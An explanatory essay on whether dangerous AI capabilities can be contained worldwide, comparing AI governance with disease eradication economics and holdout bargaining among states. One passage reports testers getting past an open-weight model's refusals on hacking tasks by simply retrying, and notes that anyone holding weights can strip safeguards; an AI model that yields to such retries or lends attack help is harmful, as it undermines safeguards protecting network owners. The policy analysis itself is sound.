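# Can dangerous AI capabilities be contained globally, or only suppressed locally?

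## What would it mean to contain a dangerous AI capability?

A dangerous AI capability is something an AI model can do that could cause large-scale harm directly, or that would help someone build a model that could. Containing it means keeping it from people who would misuse it, or from everyone. Companies and governments already try to do this in part by restricting who may use certain models, guarding the model files and controlling exports of advanced chips. It is unclear whether these efforts could ever eradicate a capability worldwide, as health workers eradicated smallpox, or whether they can only suppress it in some places for as long as someone keeps funding them.

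### Training, running and releasing a model

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of many simple processing units joined by connections of differing strength. Each strength is a number called a weight. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers train the network by feeding it huge quantities of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The first stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Cheaper rounds of refinement follow. The result is a file containing the model's weights, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model.

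Running a trained model, which is called inference, takes far less equipment than training one. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) writes that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes a single cluster of a few GPUs. (Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have drafted an international agreement to halt frontier development.) The weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Inspectors trying to find someone running a stolen model may therefore have to look for one rack of machines in a back room, rather than the data centre that a large training run needs.

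Developers release models in two main ways. With a closed-weight model, the company keeps the model file and lets customers send requests to it, so the company can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the file, run it and modify it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists several benefits of open release: users can keep their data on their own machines, the provider can't change the model they are using, and some safety research requires the weights. But the developer permanently loses control of the model, and users can remove its safeguards and run copies where nobody is monitoring. The safeguards included in the file may also be weak. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused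 some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

### The capabilities that cause the worry

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation group METR counts twelve companies with published policies on dangerous capabilities. Every policy in its original 2024 review relied on capability thresholds. METR's examples include hacking, help with biological weapons and the automation of AI research, all of which come up often.

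Hacking is the easiest of these dangerous capabilities to measure, because testers can build a fake company network and have a model attack it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The designers had not deliberately left a way in. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures the models' abilities but is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could get from them. For containment, the abilities matter more, because a thief who has the weights can switch off the safeguards too.

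Evidence on biological weapons is more indirect. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing such weapons. This is weaker evidence than a finding that the models would provide such help.

Automated AI research differs from the other capabilities because a model that designs better models does no harm by doing so, but the models it builds might. Barnett counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm itself, can substantially help to develop one that does, or could be modified to do either. This definition includes models that are harmless as they stand, so a government that adopted it would have to contain far more than one concerned only with direct harm. Barnett defines the term this broadly because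 a regime that permits a harmless-looking model may lose the chance to stop its successor. Anyone who expects automated research to speed up AI development only modestly can reasonably use a narrower definition, which would make containment easier.

### Control, elimination and eradication

Public health has standard terms for suppressing a danger and for getting rid of it. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Eradication versus control*, defines control as public policy that reduces the circulation of an infectious agent below the level that would result if individuals acted independently. Elimination is control strong enough to prevent an epidemic in a given area. Eradication is elimination everywhere at the same time, so it is global, whereas control and elimination are local. According to *Elimination and eradication goals for communicable diseases*, smallpox is the only human disease that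 a deliberate campaign has eradicated, and programmes against malaria, hookworm and yellow fever failed.

For AI, control might look like this. A country obliges every company that sells access to a hacking-capable model to check who its customers are, and to block attack requests from all but approved security professionals. Attacks become rarer without stopping, and they pick up again if the law lapses. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, already runs a scheme of this kind voluntarily, with three tiers of access for security teams. By Barrett's definition a voluntary scheme isn't yet control. It belongs to the baseline, the amount of precaution that actors take for their own reasons, and control starts where public policy pushes past that. (It is easy to credit a law with precautions that companies were taking anyway.)

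Elimination would mean a national ban on models that can help design biological weapons, enforced so well that no copy remains in the country. *Towards the endgame and beyond* defines elimination more strictly than Barrett does, requiring zero cases in the area, and zero is the right standard for AI because one copy is enough to run a model. But a 1982 conference report, quoted in *How absolute is zero?*, a history of malaria definitions, calls elimination "reversible by importation of infection from other areas", and importing a model takes one download. The ban would also protect people less than a vaccination campaign does. Vaccinated people have some protection against infections that travellers bring in, but a country that has eliminated hacking models is still exposed to attackers who run them from abroad.

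Global containment, the counterpart of eradication, means that no actor outside an agreed set, which may be empty, has the capability. For example, before any model can automate AI research, every state might ban the training runs that could produce one and successfully enforce the ban everywhere.

The analogy with vaccination is imperfect, partly because model weights can survive without spreading. A vaccination campaign breaks the chain of transmission. Once each case infects fewer than one other person on average, the disease dies out in the area without anyone having to find the last germ. But a copy of the weights on a disk will run as well in ten years as it does today if someone still has the hardware.

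Demand differs as well. Hardly anyone wants smallpox around, but the skill needed to break into a network is also useful for finding flaws that need fixing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that the maintainers then fixed it. Containing a capability like that also deprives defenders of a way to find such flaws.

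The last clause of the standard definition of eradication is the hardest to apply to AI. *Towards the endgame and beyond* describes eradication as permanent, "with no more risk of reintroduction". Even if a dangerous capability were removed from every computer on Earth, it could come back if somebody trained another model.

### A file, a level of capability, or the knowledge behind it

Containing a dangerous AI capability can mean restricting access to one model's weights file, preventing anyone from reaching that level of capability by any means, or keeping the knowledge of how to reach it from spreading. People confuse these goals and can easily mistake containing the file for containing the capability.

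Mythos Preview shows how a dangerous capability can appear elsewhere even if a developer guards its model's weights perfectly. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and said that it did not plan to make it generally available. It gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In the same month, AISI was also testing GPT-5.5, a closed model from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results for both models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulated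 network. But OpenAI had developed a model that could complete a simulated attack on a company, and it had done so without Anthropic's weights.

So the file could be safe while the capability appeared elsewhere. Anthropic expected this, writing that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate". The second developer also kept its weights closed, which left two companies to watch instead of one, and that is still manageable. The number grows quickly once open-weight developers catch up. Recent estimates of their lag on hacking are four to seven months in AISI's tests and six to seven in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI.

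A capability can also spread without anyone copying the model's weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher" by training it on the teacher's outputs. Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers have produced highly capable models from as few as 1,000 of a leading model's answers. Distillation can't push past the best existing models, because it needs one as a teacher, but it can spread their capabilities. Protecting a closed model's weights from theft doesn't stop a customer from collecting its answers and using them to train another model.

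Knowledge is even harder to pin down. It includes training methods, recipes for preparing data, and many small tricks that let developers get more out of the same chips. Policy proposals treat it as a separate problem. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists securing weights and securing algorithmic secrets as distinct measures. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) distinguishes between preventing the development of models that can do AI research, preventing the spread of those models, and preventing the spread of algorithms and data.

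Producing such knowledge may not take much equipment. Scher cites an earlier investigation by Barnett into the algorithmic innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had come up with around half of them using less computing power than eight H100s, a type of data-centre chip. That is more than most people own, but Scher considers it small enough to be effectively undetectable.

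Containing knowledge is probably less hopeless than the figure suggests. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to learn which ideas matter at the frontier, and using more chips makes them easier to spot. Few people can do this work, and Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate. Both limits depend on how AI research is done now. The limit on people disappears if AI systems take over the research, because they are easy to copy and harder to find than people.

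The distinction between having a model's weights and knowing how to build a model would also be less clear for a system that can automate AI research. Someone who steals the weights of a hacking model can run and adapt it, but doesn't learn how to build the next one. A stolen model that can automate AI research could work that out for the thief. It would need only inference to start, though testing its ideas at scale might still require many chips.

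Global containment, as defined above, concerns the level of capability. Guarding files and restricting research are ways to achieve it, but neither helps much if a determined developer can reach the same level another way.

### Contained from whom?

Some proposals call for nonproliferation, which would leave the capability with a few states or companies and keep it from everyone else. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview, is a small private version of this, in which one company holds the weights and chosen partners may use the model for defence. Others call for prohibition, which would leave nobody with the capability. Under Barnett's plan, for example, states would ban all training above a compute threshold, a legal limit on the amount of computation used to train a model, and check each other's compliance. Existing models that aren't catastrophically dangerous could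 stay in use.

The term "nonproliferation" comes from nuclear policy and calls to mind centrifuges, which a state must build or import and which inspectors can visit. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that openly released weights are more like encryption, which spreads as a file. The paper is sceptical of restricting access to models and concludes that governance should move to the hardware. Barnett wants a much harsher regime but also focuses on chips, for much the same reason: they are physical, and states can count them.

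The main argument for nonproliferation is that prohibition gives up the capability's benefits. Mythos Preview found thousands of severe software flaws within weeks, and if it had been banned, those flaws would still exist, undiscovered. The strongest developers may also be more willing to accept a rule that lets them keep what they have. But each holder has to guard its copy indefinitely, and outsiders can't reliably check that it has made no others. Barnett thinks this is so difficult that never training the model would cost far less. Excluded states would also have a lasting reason to build their own.

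The choice between nonproliferation and prohibition changes who counts as a holdout, meaning a state, company or group that keeps, develops or releases what the others have given up. Under nonproliferation, the holdout is typically a newcomer trying to catch up with the leaders. Under prohibition, it may be a leader that won't stop, such as the United States or China, and pressuring a leader is very different from pressuring a newcomer.

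Global containment of a capability depends on whether an agreement can cover every actor able to reach it, including the least willing and the hardest to detect. It also depends on how much money and intrusive inspection that coverage would require, what benefits would be lost, and whether the effort could ever stop. A 1993 task force, quoted in *Possible Paths to Measles Eradication*, defined eradication as reducing a disease to zero and thereby "obviating the necessity for further control measures". Much of the economic case for eradicating a disease rests on no longer having to pay for precautions. If someone can always train the dangerous model again, inspections can never end, and even a worldwide ban would be control rather than eradication.

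## Why does eradication turn on the last few holdouts?

Countries can stop paying for precautions against a disease only once it is gone everywhere, so if even one country still has it, all the others must keep paying. A short calculation shows how much that country must do to eliminate the disease and how much every country gains when it does.

### The least-covered country decides

Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, a paper from 2003, starts with a number that epidemiologists call R0. It is the average number of people whom one infected person infects in a population where nobody is immune. For polio it is about 6. If a share p of the population is immune and people mix evenly, only the remaining 1 − p can catch the disease, and each case leads to

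R = (1 − p) × R0

new cases. An outbreak shrinks when R is below 1, and R reaches 1 when p equals 1 − 1/R0. For polio that is 1 − 1/6, or about 83 per cent. In a country where 80 per cent of people are immune, each case produces 1.2 more and polio keeps spreading. At 85 per cent each case produces 0.9 and the disease dies out, though slowly: a thousand cases take about 22 rounds of infection to fall below a hundred.

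So a country can leave roughly one person in six unprotected and still get rid of polio. The people it misses are fairly safe because those around them don't pass the disease on, an effect called herd immunity. To get rid of measles, whose R0 can be more than twice polio's, a country has to leave fewer than one person in twelve unprotected.

Extra protection in one country doesn't make up for a shortfall in another. Take two countries of equal size, one with 97 per cent of its people immune and the other with 75. The average is 86 per cent, which is above the threshold, but polio goes on circulating in the second country and travellers keep carrying it into the first. The average would be the right figure only if everybody on Earth were equally likely to meet everybody else. Since people mostly meet their neighbours, Barrett's condition for eradication is that the lowest coverage in any country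 must reach the threshold:

min(p1, p2, …, pN) ≥ 1 − 1/R0

Economists call eradication a weakest-link problem because whoever does least determines the result for everyone. If 199 countries vaccinate 97 per cent of their people and one stops at 75, the world still has polio.

If anything, the formula understates how hard it often is to eliminate a disease where health services are weakest. Barrett assumes a vaccine that always works and an R0 that is the same everywhere. Crowding raises R0, which is partly why smallpox was harder to eliminate on the Indian subcontinent than in Africa. Vaccines can also work less well in poor places. *Towards the endgame and beyond* reports that gut parasites weakened the response to oral polio vaccine so much that children in parts of India needed six or seven doses.

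Herd immunity has no counterpart in AI, so the threshold for eradication is effectively 100 per cent. If five in six of a country's laboratories give up a dangerous model, the rest can still run it.

### The eradication dividend

A country with polio vaccination coverage just below the threshold pays almost as much for vaccine as a country just above it. But the first country has to keep paying forever, while the second can stop once every other country has also reached the threshold. The permanent savings from then on are the eradication dividend.

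Economists value the dividend by dividing the yearly saving by a discount rate, the percentage by which they mark down money for each year of waiting. At 3 per cent, saving one dollar a year for ever is worth about $33 today. Barrett's *Eradication versus control* cites an estimate that ending polio vaccination would save the world $1.5 billion a year, so at that rate the polio dividend is worth about $50 billion.

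Because a sum that large comes only once the disease is eradicated, stopping just short is a poor choice. In *Optimal Disease Eradication*, Barrett and Hoel (2007) found that where eradication is feasible, the best policy is either a low vaccination rate or eradication, never a permanently high rate. Under some special conditions, the choice is between eradicating the disease and not vaccinating at all.

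Suppose, as an invented example, that holding a disease just short of extinction costs $100 million a year. Paid forever and discounted at 3 per cent, that comes to about $3.3 billion. If spending an extra $50 million a year for ten years would eradicate the disease, after which all spending stops, the total would be about $1.3 billion, and fewer people would fall ill. Eradication would remain cheaper unless the extra spending exceeded about $290 million a year.

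In theory, moving from very high control to eradication is cheap, because it takes only a slightly higher vaccination rate. In practice, the last step can cost far more than the ones before it, or be impossible while a war lasts. Barrett and Hoel's result therefore implies that a government planning to keep a disease very rare for ever should have good reason to think it can't eradicate it, not that governments should attempt eradication whenever a disease becomes rare.

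The dividend also depends on ending precautions. *Sustaining a Polio-free World*, the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's current plan, presented to governments in May 2026, calls for investment in detecting and responding to the virus "long after the last case is found". That spending reduces the dividend by an equal amount.

The cost of eradication also depends on timing. Barrett points out that eradication can be worth the money when a disease has just emerged but not once it is established, because the campaign then has to vaccinate more people. An established disease has spread to many places, and each year's births give it new people to infect. In 2003 health workers had no vaccine for SARS, a new and deadly respiratory disease, but they stopped it within months by isolating patients and quarantining their contacts. This was practical because there were only some thousands of cases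 to trace. If SARS had become established as measles did, nobody could have traced it that way. The same reasoning favours restricting a dangerous AI capability before anyone has it, though a government that acts this early has to pay for the restrictions while the danger is still only a forecast.

### What smallpox cost and what it saved

Smallpox is the best case for eradication. In 1967 it still killed 1.5 to 2 million people a year in developing countries, although rich countries had already eliminated it. Barrett puts international funding for the campaign at about $100 million over about ten years, and the benefit to the world at about $1.35 billion a year, enough to recover the donors' money in under a month.

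He has published two quite different ratios of benefits to costs. *Eradication versus control* gives the higher one, 450:1. It divides the $1.35 billion by a 3 per cent discount rate to get $45 billion, then compares that with the $100 million of international funding. This leaves out what the affected countries spent themselves, about two thirds of the cost of eliminating the disease there. *Towards the endgame and beyond* puts the full cost at $298 million and gives a ratio of 159:1 on that basis.

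Barrett's 2003 paper gives the lower ratio, 90:1, without listing the costs behind it. A total cost of about $300 million and a discount rate of 5 per cent would produce exactly that figure, so he probably counted everyone's spending and used a higher discount rate. Even at the lower ratio, the benefits of eradicating smallpox far exceeded the costs.

These ratios are for a campaign that worked, though, and nobody in 1967 knew that it would. Earlier eradication campaigns had failed or were failing, and the malaria campaign alone cost more than $2 billion. A government deciding whether to begin should multiply the benefit by the chance of success. Even a one per cent chance would have justified the cost at 450:1, but it would have fallen just short at 90:1.

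The smallpox campaign also came close to failing. D.A. Henderson, who led it, later wrote that it succeeded "by only the narrowest of margins". Governments at the World Health Organization (WHO) approved its first budget by only two votes, and it provided $50,000 for each country that needed a programme. For the first seven years, cash donations totalled less than $200,000 a year. The campaign remained short of money even after it had shown that it could work.

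A country can hold up eradication because it is unable to do more or because it has more urgent problems. Both happened with smallpox, and refusal to take part was a small part of the trouble. India stood to gain about as much from eradication as the United States, which saved about $150 million a year, and finishing the job cost India only about $17 million extra. But India had tried to eliminate smallpox by itself and failed because it lacked the technical and managerial expertise. Money and expert help can fix that problem, and they did in India. Ethiopia had a famine to deal with, and the smallpox circulating there was a mild form.

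### Guinea worm and polio near zero

Guinea worm is a parasite that people catch by drinking water containing infected water fleas. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long emerges painfully through the skin. There is no vaccine or cure, so health workers teach villagers to filter their water, treat ponds with larvicide and keep patients out of them. *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game* (Fitzpatrick, Sankara and colleagues, 2017) reports that these methods cut cases from an estimated 3.5 million in 21 countries in 1986 to 25 in four countries in 2016.

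By then each remaining case was expensive. In countries where the parasite was still spreading between 2009 and 2014, median spending was $31,224 per reported case per year, ranging from $533 to $166,951. By contrast, Fitzpatrick and colleagues estimate that the programme cost about $11 per case prevented over its whole life up to 2020.

The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the last cases cost thousands of times as much to prevent as the early ones. When there are 25 cases, most of the money is spent on stopping them from becoming 25,000 again, and dividing it by 25 ignores all the infections it prevented. *The economics of malaria control and elimination* has the same problem with polio. It divides the half a billion dollars a year needed to finish eradication by that year's 27 cases, which gives $18 million per case averted. That figure would be correct only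 if polio stayed at 27 cases after everyone stopped fighting it.

There is better evidence that the last people are costly to reach. *From cervical cancer elimination to eradication of vaccine-type human papillomavirus* cites a study of what it would cost to raise measles vaccination to 90 per cent among hard-to-reach populations. Vaccinating each additional child would cost about $38 in Bangladesh and $27 in Ethiopia, compared with about $1 before the expansion. The extra money would pay for travelling to remote areas, persuading parents and keeping registers to find the children earlier rounds missed.

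The guinea worm campaign has missed target dates of 1995, 2009 and 2015. Fitzpatrick and colleagues attribute the first two failures to a shortage of money and the third mainly to armed conflict, but also to dogs unexpectedly spreading the parasite in Chad. They also compared eradication with a cheaper policy of watching for outbreaks and responding to them. If a donor will pay $500 for each year of healthy life gained, the chance that eradication is more cost-effective over the period to 2030 is close to 50%. Their assumptions favour both policies, because they have the cheaper one holding cases at the 2015 level indefinitely, which is optimistic, and eradication succeeding by 2020, which did not happen. A longer time horizon would favour eradication, since the cheaper policy requires spending on surveillance indefinitely.

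Eradication work continues after cases reach zero, because proving that something is absent requires searching wherever it might plausibly be. A country where guinea worm has circulated must search actively for at least three years without finding a locally acquired case, and then an international team inspects its records. WHO has to certify every country, including those that never recorded a case.

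Polio has been harder still. The eradication programme, which *Challenges to global measles eradication* describes as a 12-year effort, began in 1988 and had cost $9.5 billion by 2013. When Barrett wrote in 2004, planners expected to reach zero cases around 2005. *Polio health economics* cites a 2010 estimate that the net benefits would be $42–47 billion if the programme succeeded by 2012.

*Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* (Bukhari, February 2026) reported that cases were falling but that funding gaps still threatened eradication. But by 23 October, Afghanistan had confirmed 42 cases of wild polio, double the 21 it recorded in all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Pakistan, the only other country where wild polio is still endemic, reached 12 by 4 December, bringing the total for the two countries to at least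 54. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, which suggests more than 10,000 infections, nearly all of which would be missed by looking for paralysed children.

Geography helps explain why Pakistan and Afghanistan are last. Four of Pakistan's cases were in one district, Bannu. Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 12th polio case of 2026* (2026) explains that insecurity there has kept vaccinators from reaching some children. Afghan officials blame their country's increase on the large-scale return of refugees from Pakistan. War, remoteness and migration made these places hard to serve from the start, and as easier places finish, the hard ones make up a growing share of what remains. A campaign's past success is therefore a poor guide to how fast it will finish. The effort also can't shrink to match the number of cases. For its third nationwide campaign of 2026, Pakistan plans to vaccinate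 more than 45 million children in a week.

Countries that have eliminated a disease are still at risk while it persists elsewhere. Smallpox returned to Botswana from South Africa after Botswana had eliminated it. Responding to imported polio outbreaks in African countries that had been free of the wild virus cost $850 million from 2003 to 2009. That is almost three times the full cost of eradicating smallpox, without adjusting for inflation. Eliminating a disease can also make a later outbreak worse, because parents see less reason to vaccinate while the disease is absent. The number of unprotected children then grows, and a single imported case can infect more people.

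*Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative* describes critics who wanted to give up on eradicating polio. They argued in *Science* in 2006 that the money would do more good in general immunisation programmes, and proposed folding the campaign into those programmes once cases fell to 500 a year. They also argued that poor countries were diverting effort from other health problems to serve a goal that donors had chosen. India's spending gives this complaint some support. The country spent about $2.5 billion of its own money on eliminating polio, and part of that could have bought cleaner water, which prevents many other diseases.

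Barrett and Hoel's result implies that, if eradication is feasible, holding polio at a few hundred cases a year for ever is the one policy that can't be best. Fitzpatrick and colleagues cite a study that reached much the same conclusion in practice, finding that control costs less at first, but that its cumulative cost matches that of eradication after six years and is $800 million higher after 20. But the critics doubted that eradication was feasible, so both sides could accept the economics and still disagree about whether vaccinators would ever reach every district like Bannu. Twenty years later there is some evidence for each side, since polio survives in only two countries but hasn't been eradicated from them.

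### How small failure rates multiply

A weakest-link effort is fragile even when every participant is reliable. Suppose that 50 states and companies have promised to give up a dangerous AI capability, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of keeping its promise. The probability that all of them do is 0.99^50, or about 0.61. With 200 participants it is 0.13, and on average two of them break the promise. For a 95 per cent chance that all 200 comply, each must have no more than about a 1 in 3,900 chance of breaking the promise.

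The result depends on what period the 0.99 covers. If it is the chance of complying for one year, the chance that all 50 comply for ten years is below one per cent.

All these figures assume that participants fail independently of one another, which is unlikely to be true of states. If most governments comply only because the United States and China both want them to, they will tend to comply together and fail together. The chance that all 50 comply would then be higher than 0.61, and it would be 0.99 if they always acted as one. When such an agreement did fail, though, it would fail almost everywhere. Assuming independence can also make the figures too optimistic. A state that sees a rival cheat may decide to cheat as well, in which case its own chance of complying was always lower than 0.99.

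The sums leave out why a participant would break its promise. The last country to act may gain or lose by completing eradication, and Barrett distinguishes four kinds of eradication game by who gains and when.

Health workers can also try again after a failure, which the multiplication doesn't account for. When polio returns to a country that had eliminated it, they vaccinate around the outbreak and usually clear it. The failure is expensive and delays the campaign by years, but doesn't end it. If someone broke a ban on an AI capability, the other parties could try again in the same way only if they could take the capability back from the violator.

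### How eradication can come undone

Smallpox last spread naturally in Somalia in 1977. The following year a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, who worked in the same building as a smallpox laboratory, caught the disease and died. Governments later agreed to keep the remaining official samples in only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, which still hold them. WHO's member states have repeatedly put off a decision to destroy the samples, partly because some scientists want them for work on treatments and vaccines.

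There were other samples that nobody knew about. In 2014, workers clearing out a storage room at the National Institutes of Health, near Washington, found vials of smallpox from the 1950s. Tests showed that some held live virus. The vials had sat in a box for decades, including the 34 years since WHO declared the disease eradicated, and no one had deceived inspectors about them.

Destroying every vial of smallpox would no longer rule out its return either. In 2018 researchers at the University of Alberta reported that they had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox thought to be extinct in nature, in the laboratory. They said they wanted to develop a better vaccine. Horsepox isn't known to be a serious danger to people, but the work showed that scientists can recreate a virus of this family without a surviving sample. Preventing smallpox's return now requires controlling what skilled people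 make as well as the samples in storage.

Eradication lets countries stop vaccinating, which makes a return of the disease more dangerous. Countries ended routine smallpox vaccination because the disease was gone, so most people under 50 have never had the vaccine, and the population has far less immunity to an outbreak than it did in 1967. The United States still pays to keep a stockpile of smallpox vaccine, almost half a century after the last natural case.

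## When does it pay the last holdout to comply?

Other countries can't stop paying for precautions against a disease until the last country eliminates it, but that country weighs only its own costs and benefits. If it would gain by eliminating the disease, the others only have to convince it that they will eliminate it too. If it would lose by doing so, someone has to pay it or force it.

### Barrett's four games

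Barrett sorts eradication campaigns into four cases using the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. In one case, eradication would cost the world more than it is worth, so countries only control the disease. In another, countries don't need to coordinate, because each gains enough from eliminating the disease at home to do so whatever its neighbours do, as rich countries did with smallpox.

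The problem is harder when one country's best choice depends on what the others do. In a coordination game, a country doesn't benefit from eliminating the disease alone, but every country benefits from eliminating it once all the others have. Indefinite control by everyone and elimination by everyone are both equilibria, so countries can get stuck with control, the worse outcome, because each is waiting for the rest. In a prisoner's dilemma, the last country does better by refusing even after all the others have eliminated the disease, although the world as a whole would gain if it complied.

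In an invented example, a disease costs a poor country $12 million a year, and the country could eliminate it for a one-off $300 million. If its neighbours still had the disease, the country would then have to spend $10 million a year on vaccination to keep it out. Elimination would save only $2 million a year, which is worth about $67 million at a discount rate of 3 per cent, far less than it costs. If the neighbours were also free of the disease, vaccination could stop and the country would save the full $12 million a year, worth $400 million. This is a coordination game, in which the country should go ahead if it is at least 70 per cent sure that its neighbours will eliminate the disease too.

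Now suppose that half of the country's infections come from travellers. Those infections stop once the neighbours eliminate the disease, and the rest cost the country only $6 million a year. Ending them is worth $200 million, which no longer covers the $300 million price, so the country refuses. If everyone else could save $100 million a year by ending vaccination, worth about $3.3 billion, the refusal costs them 33 times what it saves the country.

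Other countries' success therefore both strengthens and weakens the last country's incentive to eliminate the disease. It makes elimination permanent, so vaccination can end, but it also reduces the harm the disease does there, which Barrett describes as importing herd immunity. He proves that in some cases coordination alone wouldn't achieve eradication even though it would be best for the world, because the last country ignores the benefit to everybody else.

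Measles may be a real example, though the evidence is mixed. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* (Sicuri, Evans and Tediosi, 2015) reviewed 43 economic studies. One found that eradicating measles would cost Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Uganda more than twice as much as controlling it, at a similar cost per death averted. Much of the savings would go to rich countries, which would no longer have to find and treat imported cases. But another study found that elimination was Uganda's most cost-effective option if it was part of a global programme. If that is right, Uganda's problem is closer to a coordination game, and a firm commitment from other countries might be enough to persuade it to take part.

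International bodies are much better at giving assurance than at using force. Barrett notes that WHO's constitution lets it adopt regulations against the spread of disease but not punish states that ignore them. By 2004, WHO had adopted such regulations only twice. Its polio staff relied instead on publicly naming countries that fell behind.

Cooperation is harder still when precautions can never end. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* (Klepac, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) modelled 15 identical countries that had to keep vaccinating for ever, and found that only three would stay in a voluntary agreement to vaccinate more. In any larger group, a member could save money by leaving, since the others' vaccination would still protect it. Members could discourage this by restricting travel to and from countries outside the agreement, but the restrictions would cost them money too.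 An AI agreement may be more like this model than like smallpox eradication, because if inspections can never end, the prospect of saving money by ending them can't persuade the last state to join.

### A simple model of an AI holdout

Imagine that every state but one has given up a dangerous AI capability. As an illustration, with numbers that are not estimates, the last state complies if

H + P + q × F ≥ V

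Here H is the harm the last holdout avoids by complying, such as accidents with its own model. P is any payment it receives for complying, V is the value of keeping the capability, F is the penalty for keeping it, and q is the chance that the other states find out.

If H is 10 and V is 4, the state complies without a payment or a threat. If V is 25, it needs another 15 to comply. The others could pay it 15 or threaten a penalty. If they had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation, the penalty would have to be 30.

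Paying 15 is enough only if the state can't secretly keep the model after taking the money. A state that cheats collects the payment until it is caught, so the payment deters cheating only through the risk of losing it. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the payment, like the penalty, would have to be 30. Model weights are easy to hide, so the chance of detection could be much lower. At 10 per cent, the payment or penalty would have to be 150.

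Suppose one holdout does 100 units of harm to the rest of the world. That could be the direct damage it does with the capability, but could also include the collapse of the agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks members would be most likely to withdraw if a state outside the agreement obtained enough chips to catch up with them. He suggests a four-month notice period, about as long as the fastest builders have needed to put up a frontier data centre.

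Paying 15, or even 30, to avoid a loss of 100 is a good bargain. But the holdout can demand up to 100 if it knows what its compliance is worth, and other states can make the same demand. If seven states each need 15, the total is 105, more than the harm it would prevent. Paying only six of them doesn't help, because one holdout is enough to cause the loss. A state that would comply for nothing also has a reason to pretend it needs payment.

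Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which someone whose consent is essential can demand more for it than they lose by giving it. Barnett points out that the problem gets worse as more states become able to build frontier models, because there are more states to appease.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, survived hold-up. India and China initially stayed out and wanted help with the cost of replacing the chemicals. India also wanted the treaty to compel Western companies to share their alternatives. According to the Indian newspaper The Hindu, industrialised countries regarded this demand as "environmental blackmail", and India failed to secure it after China softened its position. Rich countries set up a fund for poorer ones instead. Hansard (1991), the record of Britain's parliament, reports that the treaty's members agreed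 to increase the fund to $200 million at the same meeting where they welcomed China's announcement that it would join. By 2010 donors had pledged $2.7 billion.

India lost bargaining power when China settled, which suggests that holdouts are easier to deal with when they don't act together. The members also threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed out, and *Earth stewardship*, a paper on environmental policy, credits this threat with part of the treaty's success. Once most of a government's trading partners have joined, the threat may make joining the better choice even if the government would otherwise have gained by refusing. This turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

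Some theory supports rewarding early joiners and punishing late ones. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* finds that, in its climate model, the best policy is to use only rewards while few participants cooperate and to switch to punishment once enough do. When only one holdout remains, many states can share the cost of sanctions against it. But the paper also acknowledges that punishment is very hard to carry out under international agreements.

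For AI, the penalty would depend heavily on which state held out. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a scheme in which an international organisation would certify states that met its standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. This could put heavy pressure on a small country that imports its AI, but much less on one that makes its own chips and models. Finke expects that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless each had some technical means of shutting down the others' AI development. In the model, F could be small for the states whose V is largest.

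### What changes when everyone else has stopped

A dangerous AI capability is useful to whoever has it, and may be most useful to a sole owner, whereas no country gains from keeping smallpox. This is the main difference between an AI holdout and a country that still has a disease.

A capability can become more valuable to a country as others give it up. If many countries have models that find software flaws, defenders use them to repair their systems, and attackers find less to exploit. If every country but one gives up those models, more flaws remain, and the last country has more time to find them. Similarly, a country that alone had automated AI research could keep improving its models while its rivals made no progress. In the illustrative model, V might be 4 while everyone has the capability and 25 when only one state does. A state that would have given it up early would then refuse to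 be the last to do so. Each state that complied would make the next one harder to persuade.

By contrast, if a government wants a capability only out of fear that a rival has it or might build it, V falls when the rival stops. V might be 25 while the rival is still working on the capability and 4 once the rival has verifiably stopped. Such a government would never be the first to comply, but as the last holdout it would comply without a payment or a threat.

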